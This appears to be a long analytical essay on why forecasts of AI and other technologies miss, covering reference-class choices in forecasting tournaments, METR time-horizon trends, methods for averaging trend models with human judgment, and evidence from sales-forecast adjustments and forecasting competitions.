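### Too early or too late

Fye et al. and Mullins both found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too early as too late. This seems to conflict with the records of Kahn, Wiener and Kurzweil, who mostly predicted events too early.

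Part of the explanation is what the studies could measure. Mullins calculated the error in years only for events that had happened, about 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. If a forecast event for a new technology still hasn't happened, the predicted date was too early, but the average leaves that error out. The expert forecasts look too cautious because the events that did happen came about six years earlier than predicted, on average, but only 19 of the 58 forecast events had happened. For quantitative trends, 52 of 78 had happened, and the predicted dates were about half a year too early on average.

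Lists of predicted inventions have the opposite bias. They can include technologies that never arrived but omit those that nobody predicted, so judges scoring them will find many examples of excessive optimism and few of excessive caution. In *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko accepts that technology forecasts are generally too optimistic, but points to mobile phones and computers as successes that surprised even some of the people who developed them.

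Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and experts did no better in their own fields than other people did. Predictions that things would stay the same did not differ significantly in accuracy from predictions of change.

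## What the cases show about the cause of the errors

Forecasters expected too little growth in AI and solar power and too much in reactors, processors and air capture, so an explanation has to account for errors in both directions. For each of nine cases, the table gives the number of times the quantity doubled between the forecast and the result, the number of doublings by which the forecast missed, and the simple rule that came closer.

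| Forecasters | Quantity | Doublings that occurred | Error, in doublings | Closer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | MATH score, 2022 | 2.9 | 2.0 too low | No trend on record |
| AI Digest respondents | AI revenue, 2025 | 2.2 | 0.9 too low | Trend |
| LEAP experts | FrontierMath score, 2027 | 2.3 by September 2026 | 0.8 too low | Trend |
| LEAP superforecasters | 80% time horizon, 2026 | about 2.4 | about 1.2 too low | Trend |
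| Wood Mackenzie | Solar installations, 2024 | 2.4 | 2.3 too low | Trend |
| XPT superforecasters | Air capture, 2024 | about 0 | 5.0 too high | No change |
| AI Digest respondents | Public concern about technology, 2025 | 0.6 | 1.7 too high | No change |
| US Atomic Energy Commission | Nuclear capacity, 2000 | 2.1 | 3.3 too high | No change |
| Chip industry, 2001 | Clock speed, 2016 | 1.0 | 2.8 too high | No change |

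The time-horizon figures assume that the 80% horizon had reached about eight hours by November 2026.

Forecasts were too low where growth continued and too high where it slowed sharply or never started. Much of that pattern is automatic, because any forecast between the two rules will be too low if the trend continues and too high if nothing changes. The sizes of the errors are more informative. Wood Mackenzie's forecast was nearly flat and covered only 8% of the doublings that followed. The four low AI forecasts covered between 30% and 66%, so those forecasters expected a lot of growth, but less than occurred. Their forecasts resemble the halfway compromise on a logarithmic scale.

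Nine cases can't show how often forecasts are too low, since people wrote about most of them because the forecast had failed.

### Status-quo anchoring and the reasons forecasters gave

The XPT's superforecasters were far too high on air capture, and AI Digest's respondents were too high on public concern. A general habit of staying near the present should have made them too low on these questions as well, so it doesn't explain the AI errors.

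If tournament habits caused the errors, superforecasters should also have done worse than people without those habits. They did on the XPT's AI questions, but not on LEAP's questions about task length in 2026.

Forecasters' written reasons are a more direct source. Every XPT team had to summarise its members' arguments, and Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, sorted and quoted these summaries. The teams were explaining their forecasts of AI catastrophe and extinction, but much of what they wrote is about how fast AI would advance.

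Teams that expected slow progress often cited a base rate of failed predictions. One team wrote that AI development "has missed forecast attainment points before". Another mentioned Kurzweil's claims, and a third wrote that AI experts and enthusiasts had "erred on the side of extreme optimism". Other teams argued that larger models would not be enough and that general intelligence needed a new breakthrough, whose date nobody could predict.

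Forecasters who expected fast progress often extended trend lines. Some members of one team looked at how much data processing had improved over the previous 78 years, because the question covered the next 78. Another team cited continuing exponential growth in computing power. A third listed recent systems, including Minerva, and thought most researchers ten years earlier would have considered them very unlikely by 2022.

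In the passages on the pace of AI, no one argues that things will stay as they are. Both sides looked to the past, but one used the record of predictions about AI and the other used the record of AI and computing. LEAP panelists split the same way, with some starting from how rarely mathematicians solve a Millennium problem and others from how quickly AI had passed earlier tests. The written reasons therefore suggest that the low forecasts came more from the choice of reference class than from a preference for no change.

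The forecasters' explanations are imperfect evidence, though, because the tournament paid for persuasive ones, and a person can settle on a number by instinct and find a base rate for it afterwards. Reasons for thinking extinction unlikely may also differ from reasons for expecting low test scores. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's rose from 2% to 6%. The gap between the groups shrank only from ninefold to sixfold, so different views about the speed of AI progress explain little of their disagreement about risk.

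One team did argue directly against a trend. It thought the strongest argument for training compute continuing to grow as before until 2030 was that a new technology, such as optical neural networks, would suddenly cut the cost. This is the budget argument, which would have been right in 2018 but failed after 2022.

### What the experts knew

Lack of knowledge about AI explains part of the errors, since the XPT's experts were also too low on AI but by less than the superforecasters. The same ordering appears in forecasts of algorithmic progress, meaning how much more researchers get out of the same amount of computing each year. Converted from the powers of ten in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, the yearly improvement was:

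| Source | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| XPT experts | 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Epoch | 1.6-fold | 4.5-fold |

The superforecasters' range ended just below the start of Epoch's, and the experts' range barely overlapped with Epoch's. Epoch's figures are estimates, not final outcomes, but they suggest that the experts' knowledge moved their forecasts only a little in the right direction.

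People who knew much more were also surprised. OpenAI's researchers did not expect their system to solve a Millennium problem, and AI companies budgeted for less revenue growth than they got. If lack of knowledge were the main cause, the errors should have nearly disappeared among insiders.

Superforecasters may also make the same mistakes as one another. They were better than experts at predicting other participants' forecasts, but only because they were better at predicting those of other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests this may be because they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Combining forecasts from such a group removes less error than combining the same number of independent forecasts.

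### Effort, answer formats and old figures

Low effort is unlikely to have been the main cause of the errors. Hypermind's low pay and awkward answer format could have produced careless forecasts, but Samotsvety, which had neither problem, also thought a high MATH score unlikely. XPT participants had months to work on their answers. LEAP's superforecasters spent about twice as long on the early surveys as its experts did, but their later forecast of task length was not noticeably higher. These comparisons are loose because nobody assigned people to spend more or less time.

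Outdated figures caused more measurable error. They accounted for roughly half of the AI Digest respondents' error on revenue and lowered the XPT superforecasters' forecasts of spending on AI training. Organisers can fix the problem of outdated figures by showing people current numbers. LEAP does this, but its forecasts of FrontierMath scores and task length were still too low.

### A faster growth rate

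A forecast that correctly extends a trend will still be too low if growth speeds up. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Rob Wiblin describes Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines about 40 benchmarks. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024. It rose two to three times as fast after September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. Wiblin adds that other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration.

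This explanation fits the part of the 2025 revenue error that remains once the starting figure is corrected, but not the MATH and MMLU results of 2022 and 2023, which came before the acceleration.

Lack of data is also a weak excuse for LEAP's 2026 forecasts of task length, which matched METR's older growth rate months after METR had published the faster one. Panelists could still reasonably have doubted that the faster rate would last.

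Apparent accelerations sometimes fade. Wiblin reports that in the three months before his recording, Anthropic's revenue had grown at a rate that would multiply it 116-fold in a year, and that its run rate was $47 billion in May. Two more months at that pace would have brought it to about $104 billion. By the end of July it was about $65 billion, which implies roughly sevenfold growth a year. Forecasters who always switched to the newest growth rate would have avoided some of the errors on AI revenue but would have overestimated Anthropic's July run rate.

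### Which questions people ask about AI

Researchers build benchmarks on which the best systems score low but seem able to improve. A test that every system fails completely, or that every system passes, is of little use for comparing them. People who write forecasting questions then choose from the benchmarks that attract attention, so their questions are likely to concentrate on abilities that are about to improve quickly.

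The way companies train models adds to this effect. Wiblin reports that METR and others think the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest is how readily a system can learn whether its attempt worked. Benchmarks usually need tasks that a computer can grade. Those tasks also suit reinforcement learning, so benchmarks tend to measure the abilities that companies find easiest to improve.

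This selection does not excuse the low forecasts, because people had to predict the score on a particular test and could have used how fast scores on earlier tests had risen. But if question writers pick abilities that are improving quickly, forecasters can be too low on most benchmark questions without being too low about AI in general.

The cases include no forecasts about messier work. Wiblin describes experiments in which AI managers run a real café and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and official paperwork, and he considers slow progress on such work one of the main reasons to doubt that AGI is close. If the XPT had asked in 2022 how well AI would run a shop by 2024, its participants might have been about right or too optimistic. Without such forecasts, the size of the selection effect is unknown.

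### Bias by subject on forecasting platforms

A much larger body of forecasts shows the opposite bias on technology. *The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, 2026) studied about one million resolved questions from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. The questions covered 12 subjects and time horizons from hours to years. Overall, the forecasts were well calibrated, meaning events given a 70% probability happened about 70% of the time.

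The bias appeared when the researchers looked at each subject separately. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the study, the platforms on average overestimated the chance of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chance of election-related events.

This need not conflict with the low forecasts of AI test scores. Many questions on these platforms ask whether an event will happen by a date, and companies often launch products late. An average over a subject can also hide opposite errors. Suppose a platform gives a 40% chance to each of 100 products launching on time, of which 30 do, and to each of 20 AI systems reaching a certain test score, of which 12 do. Together 35% of the events happen, so the crowd looks slightly too optimistic about technology, although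 it was far too pessimistic about the tests.

Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a strong general bias towards the status quo. Forecasters with such a bias would give too little probability to change early on and correct this as the deadline approached. According to NEWSru.co.il, the forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a question's life, and later gains came mainly from better distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

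Commentators disagree about how much calibration matters. The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, was not surprised by the result and thought it could hardly be better. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, calls calibration a poor standard, because a market that gave every team in a sport without draws a 50% chance of winning would be perfectly calibrated but give no information about who will win. Its Brier score would be 0.50, while a market that gave one team a 100% chance in every game and was wrong in 1% of games would score 0.02. Decker is right that calibration is a poor measure of accuracy, but it is the right measure for finding a consistent bias in one direction, as long as the questions are similar enough to pool.

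### Revisions to AI timelines

A forecaster who consistently underestimates progress should keep revising towards faster progress. LEAP has repeated its question about how important AI will be by 2040 only once. The average forecast rose among both experts and superforecasters, but the large revisions were only slightly more often upward, with 15% of the panel making a large upward revision and 11% a large downward one. Even if all 399 panelists had answered both times and independently, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in eight. The repeat also covers only one year of news, so it can't distinguish a lasting bias from one good year for AI.

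Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive go back further, and at first the predicted dates moved much earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date for machines being able to take over all human jobs moved 48 years earlier, to 2116. The size of these shifts is uncertain, because rewording the same question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

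Many forecasts moved later during 2025. Wiblin published an explanation of this shift early in 2026 and has since said that it "might just be the worst-timed thing I've ever published", because coding agents had improved abruptly around the end of 2025 and forecasts were moving earlier again. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates earlier in the first quarter of 2026 and again in November.

Forecasters who only lagged behind a trend would have kept moving in one direction, so the change of direction in 2025 suggests that lag was not the only cause. Measured capabilities did not justify the change very well either. Wiblin notes that GPT-5 was in line with the existing trend when the public thought it a flop, and that even on the most pessimistic reading, AI was improving as fast as ever in late 2025. Some people seem to have reacted to their impressions of the newest model instead of to the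 trend, and so moved too far one way and then back.

Forecast dates for AGI have moved earlier on net since 2022, but this is weak evidence of bias. A few shared events led most forecasters to revise their dates together, so the history amounts to roughly three revisions, first earlier, then later, then earlier again. If each direction were equally likely, at least two of the three would be towards earlier dates half the time. Nobody can score the dates themselves yet, because AGI has not arrived by a definition that most forecasters accept.

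### Explanations that remain hard to separate

The cases rule out a general reluctance to predict change, and they make low effort an unlikely main cause. They also give rough estimates of the effects of outdated figures and faster growth, at least for revenue. But they can't distinguish an anchored forecast from a cautious one, because someone who picks a value halfway between no change and the trend may give the same median as someone who has thought carefully and believes that growth might stop.

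We can tell these two people apart only from a record of how often growth stops, and AI's record is short. Suppose the true chance that growth stops in a given year is 10%, but forecasters behave as though it were 30%. Four years without a stop, roughly the period since Minerva, would have a 66% chance under the true figure and a 24% chance under the forecasters' figure, a ratio of only 2.7. It would take 12 years without a stop for that ratio to reach 20. Adding more AI tests hardly helps, because the same improvements in models raise the scores on all of them.

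For solar power, about 20 such years would give odds of 150 to one, so fear of a break in the trend does little to justify two decades of flat forecasts. Counting AI's growth from 2012 would give odds of more than 30 to one, but the growth of training compute, the measure people watched most closely early in that period, slowed sharply after 2017.

The effects of habit and knowledge are also hard to separate. The XPT's superforecasters differed from its experts in their forecasting methods, familiarity with AI, social circles and how worried they were about AI before they joined. Any of these could explain the gap between the groups. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned people to training, so it could estimate the training's effect, but its questions were about geopolitics. None of the AI contests assigned some forecasters to start from the present value and others to start from the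 trend.

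## Combining trend models with human judgment

Forecasters can combine a trend line with their own judgment. Researchers have tested such combinations for decades, mostly on company sales and world events, and several AI forecasters now rely on them. The gains have been modest.

### Adjusting, averaging and allowing for a break

The most common method is to adjust a statistical forecast for information the model does not include. For example, a sales planner whose software predicts 500 units might raise the forecast to 650 because a promotion starts next month.

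Another method is to average a statistical forecast with a separately made human forecast, so that some of their errors cancel. If both are unbiased and equally accurate, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the average has an expected squared error (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either forecast. The typical error therefore shrinks by 29% if the errors are uncorrelated, but by only 5% if the correlation is 0.8.

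The last method uses the trend as the forecast for a world in which it continues, and uses judgment only to estimate how likely the trend is to break and what would happen if it did. Forecasters need judgment here because very different curves can fit the same data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Growth on their curve stopped accelerating on June 6, 2025. The curve's squared error was about a twelfth that of METR's exponential, but the comparison favours the S-curve because they fitted it to minimise errors in the horizons themselves, while METR fits a line to the logarithms of the horizons.

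There was already evidence against this S-curve. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling when growth stops accelerating. GPT-5, released two months after this curve reached that point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling was probably no more than about four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data, had passed that ceiling in November.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that is harder to dismiss, which multiplies an S-curve for the basic abilities of language models by another for reasoning. They prove that a product of several S-curves can look exponential for a long time. If five components each grow at the same rate, the total grows five times as fast as any one of them, and it loses a fifth of its original growth rate each time a component levels off. New components can hide this slowdown. The model and METR's trend gave similar forecasts until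 about July 2026, so earlier data could not have distinguished between them. Ge and colleagues conclude that predicting whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming requires knowledge of the field.

### Which scale to average on

Forecasters should usually average forecasts of a growing quantity on a logarithmic scale. Suppose one person expects a unit of computing to cost $1 and another expects $4. The plain average is $2.50. If they had expressed the same opinions as units of computing per dollar, they would have said 1 and 0.25, which average to 0.625 units per dollar, or $1.60 a unit. Averaging the logarithms gives $2 a unit either way.

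Averaging two exponential trends on a logarithmic scale gives another exponential trend, whose growth rate is the average of the two. A plain average is still the right choice for someone who needs the expected amount, such as a company budgeting for a cost that has a small chance of being very large.

Test scores need a different scale because they cannot pass 100%. The log-odds scale uses the logarithm of the odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score. A rise from 2% to 4% about doubles the odds, from 0.020 to 0.042, and so does a rise from 50% to 67% or from 96% to 98%. The log-odds scale behaves like a logarithmic scale of the score near zero and like a logarithmic scale of the failure rate near 100%.

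Suppose the best score on a test rose from 2% to 4% over the past six months. The table shows three ways to extrapolate that change.

| Time ahead | Same number of points | Same multiple of the score | Same multiple of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8% | 16% | 15% |
| 2 years | 12% | 64% | 42% |
| 3 years | 16% | 256% | 75% |

The straight-line forecast treats the rise as a gain of two points, the mistake Todd described making. Doubling the score gives an impossible score by the third year. The log-odds forecast stays close to the doubling forecast while scores are low, then levels off as it approaches the maximum.

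Forecasts should be averaged on the same scale as the trend, which here is log-odds. For the third year, the no-change forecast is 4% and the log-odds trend gives 75%. Their plain average is about 40%, while their log-odds average is 26%, the score the trend reaches after a year and a half.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the same logistic curve for the share of AI research tasks that machines can do. Its author, Thomas Kwa, chose it because it is the simplest function that turns any number into a share between zero and one. Kwa also argues that once machines do most of the work, each further unit of progress should plausibly let them take over a constant fraction of what remains.

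A test's real ceiling may be below 100% because some questions are faulty or unanswerable. A forecaster who knows the ceiling *c* can replace the ordinary odds of a score *p*, *p*/(1 − *p*), with *p*/(*c* − *p*). On SWE-bench Verified, a software repair test, the models Epoch AI had run solved only 87% of the problems between them. Doubling the ordinary odds from o3's score of 71.7% gives 84%, while doubling the adjusted odds with a ceiling of 87% gives 79%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%.

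### A forecast from January 2026

In January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in late November 2025. METR's long-run trend, a doubling every seven months, implied 1.9 doublings in the 13.2 months from that release to the end of 2026, for a horizon of about 18 hours. The trend since 2024, a doubling about every 3.5 months, implied 3.8 doublings and a horizon of about 66 hours.

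Someone who gave the two trends equal weight on a logarithmic scale would forecast 2.8 doublings, or about 34 hours, which corresponds to a doubling every 4.7 months. Averaging the doubling times instead gives 5.25 months and a forecast of only about 27 hours, because growth rates add up over the year and doubling times do not.

The next step is to estimate the chance of a stall, which here means that no model beats 4 hours 49 minutes all year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, offers a rule of thumb that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. One formula with this property gives a trend that has lasted *T* years a chance of *T*/(*T* + *t*) of lasting another *t* years. By this formula, METR's seven-year trend has a 14% chance of breaking within 13 months, and the two-year trend has a 35% chance.

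The table assumes that, without a stall, possible outcomes are spread around 34 hours with a standard deviation of one doubling, roughly the distance from the blend to either trend.

| Chance of a stall | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 hours | 34 hours | 61 hours |
| 14% | 12 hours | 30 hours | 57 hours |
| 35% | 4.8 hours | 21 hours | 48 hours |

Even a 35% chance of a stall lowers the top of the range by only about a fifth, but it lowers the bottom to the present value. A median alone would hide this, because someone who says "21 hours" may expect a year of moderate growth, or may think the outcome will be either a stall or a horizon above 30 hours.

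Cotra's median in Planned Obsolescence that month was 24 hours. A weight of about 23% on the faster trend and 77% on the slower one explains this better than a 28% chance of a stall. Either would give 24 hours, but her 20th percentile was 15 hours, so she cannot have thought a stall that likely. The AI Futures Project estimated at the time that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months, which at a constant rate would have given about 25 hours.

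METR's results of November 20, 2026 suggest a time horizon of about 40 hours. If that horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 52 hours at the end of the year. The forecasts compare with that figure as follows.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Hours | Error, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month trend | 18 | 1.5 too low |
| Cotra, January | 24 | 1.1 too low |
| Equal blend, no stall | 34 | 0.6 too low |
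| 3.5-month trend | 66 | 0.3 too high |
| Cotra, March | over 100 | at least 0.9 too high |

The fast trend alone did best, and the blend beat every human forecast. However, this is only one case, and METR changed its tasks during the year, so the errors could easily shift by half a doubling.

The blend also shows how a forecaster might have updated in February, when METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, which ruled out a stall. Restarting the blend from 12 hours gives about 59 hours for the end of the year. METR's interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a forecaster could reasonably have averaged 59 with the earlier 34 to get about 45. Cotra, by comparison, raised her forecast from 24 hours to over 100.

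A similar calculation for the 80% horizon starts from the record of 1.5 hours on April 20, and the equal blend gives 5.2 hours by the end of the year. In the spring, the LEAP panel's experts forecast 3.4 hours and its superforecasters forecast 3.5.

### How managers adjust sales forecasts

The best evidence on adjustments comes from businesses, where planners revise thousands of computer forecasts and soon learn what customers bought. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four British-based companies. At three of the companies, people's adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, and small ones often made forecasts worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction.

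*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) gives more detail on the same four companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Planners at the food company adjusted 91% of their forecasts. Outside the retailer, adjustments cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Making only the downward adjustments would have cut it by over 20 points. More than a third of the upward adjustments were in the wrong direction, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute to optimism about promotions and price cuts.

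They explain that large adjustments are valuable because making one takes nerve, so planners do it only when they have reliable information. Planners often make small adjustments to show they are still doing the job, or to hedge against a rumour. Size itself therefore did not cause the improvement, and a forecaster would gain nothing by doubling every adjustment.

At the retailer, upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But its planners were often estimating how much stock they needed to avoid running out, rather than expected sales. Technology forecasters can make a similar mistake if one reports the most likely date and another reports a date by which policymakers should be ready.

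Sales planners tended to forecast too much growth, whereas most forecasts of AI progress were too low. In general, an adjustment needs a specific reason. Cotra's January adjustment to the long-run trend was small, moving the forecast by only about a quarter of a doubling when the two trends she was weighing were almost two doublings apart.

Planners also paid too much attention to recent data. At one company they refused to use sales figures more than three years old because "back then the trends were different", and some planners fitted their models to only the last six months. Fildes and Goodwin found no sign that anyone had tested the claim. On METR's time horizons, by contrast, the recent trend was the better guide in 2026. How much history to use is a judgment that forecasters can check by testing which window would have best predicted past values.

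### The M4 competition

Forecasting researchers have also run contests between methods on large collections of data. M4, the fourth in a line of contests that began more than 45 years ago, ran from January to May 2018 and used 100,000 real data series, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*. The data covered business, finance, industry and population, at intervals from an hour to a year.

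*The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical approaches. The winner, a hybrid of statistical and machine-learning techniques, had an average percentage error close to 10% lower than the organisers' benchmark, a simple combination of methods. The runner-up averaged seven statistical methods and one machine-learning method, using weights learned by an algorithm. Both also estimated their uncertainty well, with about 95% of outcomes falling inside their 95% ranges.

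None of the six methods that used only machine learning beat the benchmark, and only one beat a seasonally adjusted no-change forecast.

No method in M4 used human judgment about individual series, so the contest is evidence for combining forecasts in general but not for combining models with people. It also shows that a no-change forecast is hard to beat on ordinary data, even for sophisticated methods. Probably few of the series grew as fast as solar power or AI companies' revenue.

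### The US Hybrid Forecasting Competition

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which had funded the Good Judgment Project, directly tested combining human reasoning with automated systems in a later programme that ended in May 2020. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* reports a 10% gain in accuracy over a human-only baseline.

*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, one of the competing systems. In a trial from April to November 2019, 1,085 people forecast 398 questions on subjects such as elections, exchange rates, flu cases and oil prices. The questions stayed open for 87 days on average. A control group of 538 people worked without charts or models. The researchers randomly divided the other 547 into groups that saw past data, past data with a model's forecast, or both with the option to change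 the model's settings.

*Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) reports that SAGE's best official combination had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.3065, compared with 0.3398 for the best human-only combination. SAGE's combination gave a model's forecast the same weight as the forecasts of eight average people on questions about data series and four on other questions.

Adding the models at that final stage produced only 3% of the improvement. Applying SAGE's method of weighting people to the control group's forecasts produced 31%, and adding the forecasts of SAGE's own participants produced the other 66%. SAGE's best combination drew on both groups, about twice as many people as the control, so some of the 10% improvement may come from the larger crowd.

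The models may have helped more by informing the participants. People who could see a model's forecast produced combined forecasts 6% better than those of people who saw only the data. Only the skilled forecasters benefited, while average ones with a model did no better than the control group without one. None of these separate effects was statistically significant. Participants who could change the model's settings rarely did so.

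Models and people often did badly on different questions. The best simple model, an average of two standard time-series methods, beat the average person but was slightly worse than the best combination of people's forecasts. Across questions, the correlation between the model's scores and the combination's was only 0.3, and averaging forecasts helps when the correlation is low. The researchers largely failed to predict from a question's features whether the model or the crowd would do better. Most of the models' worst forecasts came from faulty data, which a person looking at the chart might have noticed.

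The trial tested questions that closed within months, and its models were general-purpose tools for series that mostly move without a steady trend. It supports using models to check human forecasts, but it is weak evidence about how to forecast a technology two years ahead.

### Trends and guesses in the AI Futures Model

The most detailed attempt to combine trends with judgment in AI is the AI Futures Model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* introduced in December 2025. It forecasts when an automated coder will arrive. The method has four main steps:

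1. The model relates METR's time horizons to effective compute, which is the amount of computing that today's training methods would need to match a given system.
2. A forecaster guesses the time horizon at which AI could do all of a company's coding, and the fitted relationship converts that guess into an amount of effective compute.
3. The model projects growth in computing, staff and software, including the speed-up from AI that already does part of the coding.
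4. It repeats the calculation many times with different settings, and so produces a range of dates.

Data support only some of the model's settings. The rest are intuitive guesses, and users can enter their own. Kokotajlo and Lifland then adjusted the results a second time. Kokotajlo added a year to all of the model's dates and widened his range, giving a 9% chance of extreme developments by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that general AI would not arrive even by 2050. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

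Lifland had a reason to distrust the model, because outside critics had found errors in the group's earlier one. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that correcting those errors moved one median from August 2027 to November 2029. The response argues that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, and that intuition with a model is better. But a shift of more than two years suggests that the earlier model's apparent precision was misleading.

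The December version of the model put one milestone three to five years later than the old version did. This was mostly because the group changed how it modelled AI's contribution to AI research, and less because of new data.

Kwa mainly objects that the model is too complex. It has 33 parameters, yet its result depends heavily on one, which sets whether each doubling is easier than the last. In comments on the model, he also argued that a time horizon of several years has no clear meaning, because long projects involve feedback from managers, and that nobody knows how a given horizon translates into faster research.

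His alternative has eight parameters and does not use time horizons. In it, *f* is the share of AI research tasks that machines can do. If people are the bottleneck on the rest, research labour is 1/(1 − *f*) times as productive, so automating half the tasks doubles productivity and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. As effective compute grows, *f* rises along a logistic curve. METR gives the model's median date for 99% automation as late 2032.

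A model with fewer parameters still depends on guesses, though they are easier to see. One is how much more effective compute AI needs to go from doing 50% of the tasks to doing 73%. Kwa's range is about 4.5-fold to 67-fold. He also notes that he cannot test the model on past data, because AI did little AI research before 2025. Ge and colleagues would add that both models leave open whether the trend continues.

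In December, Kokotajlo and Lifland chose adjustments that made the forecast later, but within months the AI Futures Project reported that both had moved their dates earlier. The adjustments may still prove right, since the milestone has not arrived. But an adjustment for "unknown mistakes" is hard to learn from, because later events can't show whether it was the right size.

### AI systems on data-series questions

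Some AI systems now do both the trend modeling and the judgment without a person. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI systems matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench's data-series questions in May 2026. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

Language models are well suited to looking up a data series and working out how often it moves by a given amount. The leading systems also do something closer to judgment. Cassi AI's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and averages forecasts from several models. Another model then weighs the reasoning behind those forecasts and adjusts the average to reach a final probability.

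The preliminary leaderboard ranks entries after about ten days, when most series have barely moved. A system could do very well on it and still handle a two-year exponential trend badly. The institute planned to add questions in autumn 2026 that require a range of values, which would show more about how systems handle growth.

### Errors that survive combination

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between forecasts. Suppose two forecasts are both one doubling too low on average, and each also has an independent random error of one doubling. Each forecast's typical total error is √2, or 1.41 doublings. Averaging the two reduces it to 1.22, but averaging more such forecasts cannot reduce it below one.

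Specialists and models erred in the same direction on most of the energy costs that Meng and colleagues studied, as did superforecasters and experts on the XPT's AI questions. On the XPT's MATH question, adding a trend forecast to the human forecasts would have helped because the trend forecast erred in the opposite direction.

A forecaster can also count the same possible slowdown several times. In the time-horizon example, giving equal weight to the slower trend already allows for a slowdown. Adding a 35% chance of a stall lowers the median from 34 hours to 21. Taking off another 20% for general caution lowers it to about 16 hours, less than the 18 hours the slower trend gives on its own. Each step sounds reasonable, but together they recreate the status-quo anchoring that the trend line was meant to correct. An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake by choosing the newest growth rate,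 assuming it will accelerate, and then adding more for breakthroughs.

To tell whether the trend or an adjustment caused a miss, forecasters need a record of the unadjusted trend, each adjustment and the reason for it. Most companies in Fildes and Goodwin's survey claimed to record their reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.
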